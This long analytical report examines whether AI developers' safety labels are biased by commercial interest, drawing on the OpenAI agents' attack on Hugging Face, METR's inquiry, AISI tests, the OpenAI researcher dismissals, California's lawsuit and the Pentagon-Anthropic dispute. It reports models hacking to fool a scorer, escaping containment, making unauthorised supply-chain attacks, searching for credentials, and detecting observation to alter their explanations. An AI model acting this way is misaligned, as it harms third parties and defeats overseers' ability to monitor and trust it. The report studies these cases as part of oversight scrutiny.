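Some of the most embarrassing facts came from OpenAI's own technical report, which disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and that staff had traced the activity to the hacking tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such missed warnings. METR could not check this part of the story because OpenAI had limited METR's investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents, which was one of the questions METR was allowed to investigate.

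OpenAI first allowed the three investigators two days on site. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, which extended their time to six days and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. A company determined to hide something probably wouldn't have done that. But METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The investigators also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

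The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack and was made by OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR reports that the agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an action was malicious. METR found no instance of the model lying but couldn't rule it out. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI. The investigators checked what they could of the agents' work.

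OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could redact any private information from the report except the general terms of the investigation, and METR also edited the tone and emphasis in response to OpenAI's comments. METR wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

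### Government tests and system cards

OpenAI claimed in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the evidence was a simulation of about 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra, or about one for every 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

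Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Socket, the targets in AISI's test were simulated maintainers of open-source software.

Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI mostly observed ordinary office coding, where there may be little reason to attack anyone, while AISI observed a hacking exercise with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking) switched off. But OpenAI's claim about scope was general, and AISI's result contradicts it in one important setting. OpenAI had already added a warning to the card on 9 September that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish reliability in other settings.

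AISI tested the model with its filters off, but customers get it with them on, so the result doesn't show that the product is unsafe to sell. The result is more relevant to a claim that the model itself respects limits, because a model that needs a filter to keep it within its instructions is not well aligned.

An earlier AISI test shows how an evaluator's choices can affect the result. AISI ran seven models through simulated networks 122 times, and some took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents. He found this unsurprising because AISI had disabled the filters and given the agents access to the live internet. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unauthorised actions, stressed that AISI had not told the agents how they could use that access. OpenAI has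 an interest in blaming the set-up, but AISI also named the missing instructions as a possible cause, despite its own interest in blaming the models.

AISI has also tested the hacking ability of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated break-in to a company network, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The simulation had no active defenders, so it may overstate how dangerous a model would be against a well-guarded target. Neither this result nor Mythos 5's behaviour with the filters off can show whether Anthropic labelled its models correctly.

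Irregular, an outside tester, broadly supported OpenAI's classification of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI rated the model Critical, its highest grade, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges. Astra solved none of the "Elite" challenges, which could mean that OpenAI's grade was cautious, but Irregular's difficulty levels don't correspond to OpenAI's threshold.

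| Developer's label or claim | Outsider's finding | Direction of disagreement | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | METR agrees, but thinks the tests may miss misbehaviour | Outsider more worried about the evidence | Unredacted report and answers to questions |
| Anthropic: risk from automated research is very low | METR agrees, but only because of outside evidence | Outsider more worried about the evidence | Some internal documents; Anthropic could veto publication |
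| OpenAI: looking up solutions was a primary driver of the Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood: the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer | Outsider slightly more worried | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model; OpenAI had a redaction right |
| OpenAI: Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol | AISI: Astra makes unauthorised attacks more often in simulations | Outsider more worried | Astra before release, with cyber classifiers off |
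| OpenAI: Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Irregular: large gains, but no Elite challenge solved | No clear disagreement | Three sets of hacking tests |

### Which way the disagreements lean

In all four disagreements, the outside reviewer was more worried than the developer, as one would expect if developers favour their own models. But even if both directions were equally likely, four independent disagreements would all go the same way one time in eight, and these four aren't independent because METR was involved in three of them. None of the disagreements led the developer to change a label.

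Outsiders' choice of what to review also biases the results in this direction. METR examined arguments that a risk was low, and a careful critic of such an argument will mostly find reasons to worry. In these cases, nobody checked as closely whether a "dangerous" label was a false alarm. METR's concern for its relationships with companies creates a bias in the opposite direction.

The value of an outsider's agreement with a developer depends on how likely the outsider was to find a problem if one existed. Suppose 10% of models have a certain dangerous ability, and reviewers never report one that isn't there. If a reviewer with narrow access would detect the ability 30% of the time, a clean review lowers the chance that the model has it from 10% to about 7%. If broader access raises the detection rate to 90%, a clean review lowers the chance to about 1%.

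Many reviews are closer to the first kind. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks and can see only a model's outputs. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Broader access would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators could repeat tests that gave surprising results and learn more about how the developer would deploy the model.

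Developers choose their outside reviewers and set the terms of access, and OpenAI kept some of that control in its autumn 2026 agreements with four assessors. A developer that expects a bad review can refuse access, so the companies with published reviews may be the more confident or more open ones.

Even an outsider with good access may share the developer's assumptions. Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, and therefore that a model unable to automate AI research could not automate the others. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It did not investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If the assumption is wrong, METR and Anthropic could have missed the same danger.

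## Cases where a developer's label carried a commercial price

Outside reviewers compare a label with the evidence for it. It also helps to consider what the developer lost or gained commercially by choosing that label, because a label that cost the developer little and rests on thin evidence invites suspicion. But these losses and gains are often hard to work out, and the people who know the most about them work for the company.

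### Labels that critics called lenient

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a set of safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a strict label that it applied as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun work on the safeguards because it thought upcoming models were increasingly likely to need them.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Among insiders, the standard had explicitly excluded only those who were highly sophisticated and under a state's control. Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against any state-compromised insider or any "sophisticated" insider, a term that covers employees with access to systems that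 process the weights. Anthropic's board approves such changes.

Anthropic called the revision minor. Critics replied that outsiders couldn't judge this because they didn't know how many employees had this kind of access. They also argued over whether "insiders" included staff at the cloud companies whose data centres Anthropic uses.

The change had commercial value only if Anthropic did not already meet the old standard. In that case, without the change, the company would have had to improve its security or show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, and either could have delayed a major product. The best innocent explanation is that the old wording committed Anthropic to more than it had intended. Some employees must handle the weights for the model to run, and stopping a determined one is much harder than keeping out an ordinary criminal. This explanation would be more convincing if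 Anthropic had made the correction months earlier.

The ASL-3 label had a commercial cost for Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits the standard with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Such filters sometimes block harmless requests too, and according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei counts the aggressive filtering of biology among the company's costly decisions. Anthropic accepted the label despite the expense and reduced part of that expense.

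Critics objected to the evidence Anthropic used to classify Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR later criticised, to conclude that the model had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. According to system card results quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026), employees estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. About half therefore thought it had at least doubled their output.

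Doubling employees' output on some tasks doesn't double the pace of research. Suppose AI can double the speed of work that takes up half of a 12-month project. That half shrinks from six months to three, so the project takes nine months and research runs only a third faster. The threshold also concerned replacing an entry-level researcher, not helping one. The survey answers are thus compatible with the lighter label, but estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20 are a weak basis for any label.

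In the most detailed criticism, *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed that Anthropic could release the model with ASL-3 protection but was dismayed that the company had relied on a staff survey. thezvi also warned that the process was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5, but judged other companies' systems to be worse.

Two facts count against commercial bias here. Anthropic had already used a staff survey for Claude Opus 4.5, so it didn't invent the method to justify releasing a difficult model. It also published a sabotage report anyway, so choosing the lighter label saved it less. However, METR showed that the survey's design favoured a reassuring answer, and the employees who took it worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

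Nine months later there was better evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Five days after the report came out, Anthropic told the securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it had revised since February.

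The February label could still have been right, since Anthropic had newer models by November and based its decision partly on future ones. The timing of the heavier label is also hard to interpret. Anthropic disclosed it nine days before its shares began trading, when bad news could have cost the company money. But hiding a known risk from investors could have led to lawsuits, and some investors may have seen faster research as good news.

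A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February 2026, concerned what a label requires. OpenAI rated this coding model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had treated a model as High in that category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI then released the model without the protection its framework required at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself. If so, OpenAI might also have broken SB 53, a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

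OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber ability with the ability to act on its own over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. An honest drafting mistake would explain the dispute, and OpenAI did give the model the stricter grade. But a strict label costs a company much less if it can decide afterwards which safeguards the label requires, and OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous rule and chose the reading that let it release the model.

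### Labels that cost the developer something

The Critical cybersecurity grade that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 had a commercial cost. OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI also had to pay for extra monitoring. Irregular's tests found large gains in hacking ability, so the simplest explanation for the grade is that OpenAI thought it was accurate.

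The Critical grade also has less flattering possible explanations. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, few people would have believed a low grade for a more capable model. A developer can also sell restricted abilities as a separate product. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has opened a model called GPT-6 Cyber to customers of its Daybreak Red programme, after the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. If those customers pay well for abilities that the public can't have, the revenue offsets part of the cost of the Critical grade.

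OpenAI presented Astra as its best aligned model so far, a claim more favourable to its sales. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that on one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. Astra had begun to detect when it was being watched and to change its explanations accordingly, which makes the fall to 3.4% less reassuring.

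Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, suspects a commercial motive. He argues that OpenAI does not have to disclose reasoning it can't read, so nothing in that reasoning can endanger a stock-market flotation. He admits he is speculating, and OpenAI published the worrying result itself. Galetti also claims that OpenAI postponed its flotation on 8 September over safety concerns. That would cost the company far more than restricting a launch, but the claim comes from an opinion column, and companies postpone flotations for many reasons.

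The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example of a developer accepting a loss, since no rule forced OpenAI to withdraw the model. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra. It gave up only the extra sales a better model would have brought before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it about seven weeks later.

OpenAI's legal position had also changed. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed the company later that month. Releasing a model known to overstep its limits would have been much riskier then than a year earlier. The threat of a lawsuit gives even a purely self-interested company a reason for caution, so the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI also acted out of conscience.

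### "Too dangerous to release" as advertising

Since at least February 2019, critics have accused AI developers of warning of danger to promote their products. That month, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

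Much of the evidence fits the charge that OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was publicity. The warning brought the model far more attention than a technical paper would normally get, at a time when OpenAI was looking for money. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in March 2019 and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. It had no text generator on sale, so withholding the model cost it little revenue. By August two recent graduates said they had reproduced the full model, which suggests that withholding it didn't offer much protection.

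The argument against the charge is that nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with the model. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. Releasing a model gradually is a reasonable way to learn about its dangers while the decision can still be reversed. An honest developer could also have given a warning that now looks like a false alarm because no misuse was visible. The model's abilities might have attracted attention and investment without any warning. OpenAI's release of the full model after others had reproduced it is ambiguous evidence of its motives, because by then withholding it protected people less and brought less publicity.

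Anthropic had much more to lose in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had access to anything similar. They included large technology companies, whose involvement also advertised the model to other businesses.

*AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI*, a polemic in the newsletter Dossier, describes warnings from companies like Anthropic as commercially useful alarm that can help to hype a stock-market flotation reportedly worth $2 trillion. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that American AI companies have few lasting advantages over cheaper rivals. Rules against dangerous models could protect these companies from open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese. Yet von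 Thun believes that many of the companies' views on safety are genuine, and even the Dossier polemic concedes that most people who warn about AI are sincere.

AISI's simulated break-in is independent evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. Anthropic therefore probably didn't make up the danger for publicity, but the test doesn't show whether the danger justified restricting access.

Delaying a release also cost money. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that by September 2026 the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If a company with a four-month lead holds back a model for two months, it loses half the time it has to sell the model's abilities before anyone offers them more cheaply. It can recover some of the lost revenue by charging the selected organisations, and the publicity may help it sell later models. Nobody outside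 the company can say whether these gains were larger than the loss.

Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among Anthropic's costly safety decisions and accepts that people could allege an ulterior motive for each. thezvi agrees that the decisions were expensive and doesn't regard any as a nefarious scheme, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, not always visible to the public, left Anthropic with little choice. For example, a company without enough computing power to serve a large model to everyone would have to limit access however safe the model was. The safety label would then cost the company nothing, because it couldn't have made the extra sales anyway.

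The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring about safety than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified. Companies may sound worried when they want rules or publicity and confident when they want customers. It is hard to judge from the words alone whether either message is sincere, so what a company gives up is better evidence.

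Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* describes a subtler benefit for companies that warn about dangerous AI. They also design and market the safeguards against it, and their warnings help sell both the AI and the safeguards. Ashootosh Chand of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat told the newspaper that developers may be best placed to understand their models' weaknesses, but that there is still a tension between creating a product and certifying its safety.

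### Accounts from testers

People who were present when a company chose its label could say more about its motives than outsiders can. Much of their testimony is about the time allowed for testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its most powerful models from months to days. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Both accounts can be true, and a tester with less time may not know how much of the work has been automated.

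Anthropic has faced the same complaint as OpenAI. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days. Thezvi would probably have approved the release after proper testing, so the objection was to Anthropic's confidence, not its label.

Testing can also come too late to influence a decision. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo points out that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in showing that brief tests fail, because it wanted a permanent place inside the companies, but it would also know from experience how late its access came.

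By contrast, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company gave outside testers early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the models' reasoning directly. That doesn't mean every tester had enough time with every model. Companies naturally describe their best arrangements while testers remember the worst ones, so a log of who received which version, and how many days before release, would be more useful than either account.

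Short testing saves a company money whatever its motive, because a finished model earns nothing until the company sells it. A company that underestimates how long testing takes will also cut it short. Short testing would be stronger evidence of a commercial motive if the same company regularly gave testers more time with models it had no immediate plan to sell.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The most serious accusations came from three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

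Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that the company gave its reason for firing him only verbally, citing how he had communicated with METR but not specifying what he had said or when. He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and believed these warnings were the real reason. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

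OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It praised the three for challenging ideas and said it agreed with them about the need for outside assessors and for models whose reasoning people can monitor.

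Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could have broken a confidentiality rule while talking to METR, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule more strictly because the conversations embarrassed it. To tell a fair dismissal from a pretext, an investigator would need to see the messages and find out how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule without criticising the company. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects the people concerned but prevents anyone from checking its account. The researchers, too, have an interest in the outcome, because they want to clear their names.

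Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not drop METR outright. In November it announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Korbak said the agreements fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements existed yet and that it expected to deepen them.

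Even a justified dismissal can make safety labels less reliable if it discourages other employees from talking to assessors. CNBC (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI again denies the allegations and says that it remains committed to outside evaluation. None of the three has publicly tied the dismissals to a particular model's grade, so the dispute is evidence about the conditions under which OpenAI assigns labels and only indirect evidence about whether it has assigned a wrong one.

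### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tested its models, broke consumer protection law and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on these allegations. He wants a court to order safer testing and make the company pay for the alleged violations.

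The complaint alleges in part that what OpenAI told the public differed from what it knew. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of a statement from Bonta's office, the company assured people that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* also reports an allegation that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them.

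Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of an internal culture that he says puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He is alleging commercial bias, but a containment failure is weak evidence for it. Carelessness and inexperience also cause security failures, and a company can wrongly believe that its test environment is secure. Internal messages in which managers rejected a safeguard because it would delay a launch would be much stronger evidence. The lawsuit could reveal such messages or show that there aren't any.

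OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical report, the independent report and the company's stronger safeguards. Disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, but the state also accuses it of obstructing the inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

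Bonta, an elected Democrat, can gain politically from confronting an unpopular company, but California depends heavily on AI money. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Suing one of its largest sources of growth goes against the state's financial interest, which makes the suit somewhat more credible but doesn't prove the allegations.

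### Why these cases can't give a rate of bias

The number of cases on each side is weak evidence of whether developers are usually lenient or usually careful, because people noticed these cases for being controversial or expensive. People rarely write about a correct label that caused no trouble, and a lenient label that caused none may stay hidden.

The public record of disputes can look the same whether commercial interest distorts few labels or many. Suppose developers assign 100 labels and commercial interest distorts 10 of them. If half of the distorted labels and one in 18 of the fair ones lead to a public dispute, there will be ten disputes, five of them over distorted labels. If commercial interest instead distorts 50 labels, and one in ten of both kinds leads to a dispute, the numbers of disputes will be the same, although distortion is five times as common. In practice, outsiders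 also can't tell which disputes are justified, which makes the rate of distortion even harder to estimate.

Selection bias gets worse when people collect examples to support a position. In the exchange that thezvi describes, the critic Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic decisions that cast doubt on its commitment to safety, including the loss of its old pledge to pause. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, and a longer list would mostly reflect more time spent looking.

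To estimate the rate, researchers would need a record of every labelling decision over some period, including close calls and decisions about models that were never released to the public. For each decision, they would need the evidence available at the time, the revenue at stake and a verdict from someone who didn't know which label the company wanted.

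## The military as labeller of the AI it buys and uses

Armed forces decide for themselves which AI systems are fit for their own use, so, like developers, they have a stake in the labels they assign.

### How armed forces clear their own weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon, usually through lawyers in its defence ministry or armed forces. The treaty doesn't require it to publish the result, and few states do. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

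In a legal review, lawyers assess whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, for example by aiming it at combatants without hitting everyone nearby. The review doesn't establish how often the weapon fails. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or a means of warfare, so an AI system may not be reviewed even if it influences who is killed.

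The Pentagon has an extra procedure for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. All of them work for the department that wants the weapon. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive this senior review, though not the legal one. Delay can cost lives in a war, but the waiver also removes a check when the military most wants approval. The Pentagon doesn't publish its decisions, though Congress has required yearly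 reports on approvals since its defence act for 2025.

The Pentagon's most independent evaluator is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983. The armed services test weapons under realistic conditions, and the director's office approves the test plans for important programmes and evaluates the results. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, and publishes an unclassified annual report. A major weapons programme can't go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. Federal law also generally bars a contractor's employees from taking part in operational tests of that contractor's major systems. No AI company gives outsiders comparable power over its releases. But much of the AI software the Pentagon buys isn't part of a major weapons programme, so the production rule doesn't apply to it.

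In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive. This cut about half its staff, which had numbered 94, according to MIT Technology Review. Hegseth's memo said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the quick delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is far more than 48 salaries, so most of the saving would presumably come from contractors and other spending.

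CNN reported another possible reason, citing officials who said the order followed concern about the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield. If that is right, the people who wanted the system weakened the body that would have judged it. The stated reason may also be true, since large test offices can duplicate work. The armed services still test their own weapons, but their testers report to leaders who want those weapons in service, and fewer outsiders now check their work. The cut doesn't show that any particular AI system got a lenient evaluation.

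### A contract with two limits

The Pentagon's best-documented label for an AI product is adverse. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

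Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract imposed these two limits. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic remove all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. A developer is well placed to judge its own model's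 reliability, but how far surveillance should go is a political question on which it has no special authority.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other companies as well as Anthropic. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to a report carried by the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the dispute was more about who would decide on future uses of Claude than about a use the Pentagon had planned.

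Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

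Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even for work unrelated to the military.

### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth formalised the label in early March under two laws. Both required him to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

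| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Which court ruled? | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
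| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Lin, who had already blocked the measures temporarily in March, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on the timing of the punishment, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the Pentagon's risk memo listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons the danger had grown.

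The government answered that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it wouldn't have kept negotiating after Amodei's statement if its real objection had been to his speech. Lin found that the record suggested otherwise. The two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and the Pentagon had not recorded any supply chain risk before March. On 4 March, after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In her view, officials were willing to do business with Anthropic once they had punished it publicly.

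Michael had also written the risk memo, the only analysis behind this designation. The four-page memo was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering. He was assessing the danger posed by a supplier he was bargaining with, so his assessment was far from independent.

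Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't access a model after delivering it, and the government didn't contest this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found no basis for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur.

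The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and such restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

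Lin had found these incidents less persuasive. In the one refusal she discussed, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier had prompted the concern about the overseas operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use.

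### Why good intentions did not help Anthropic

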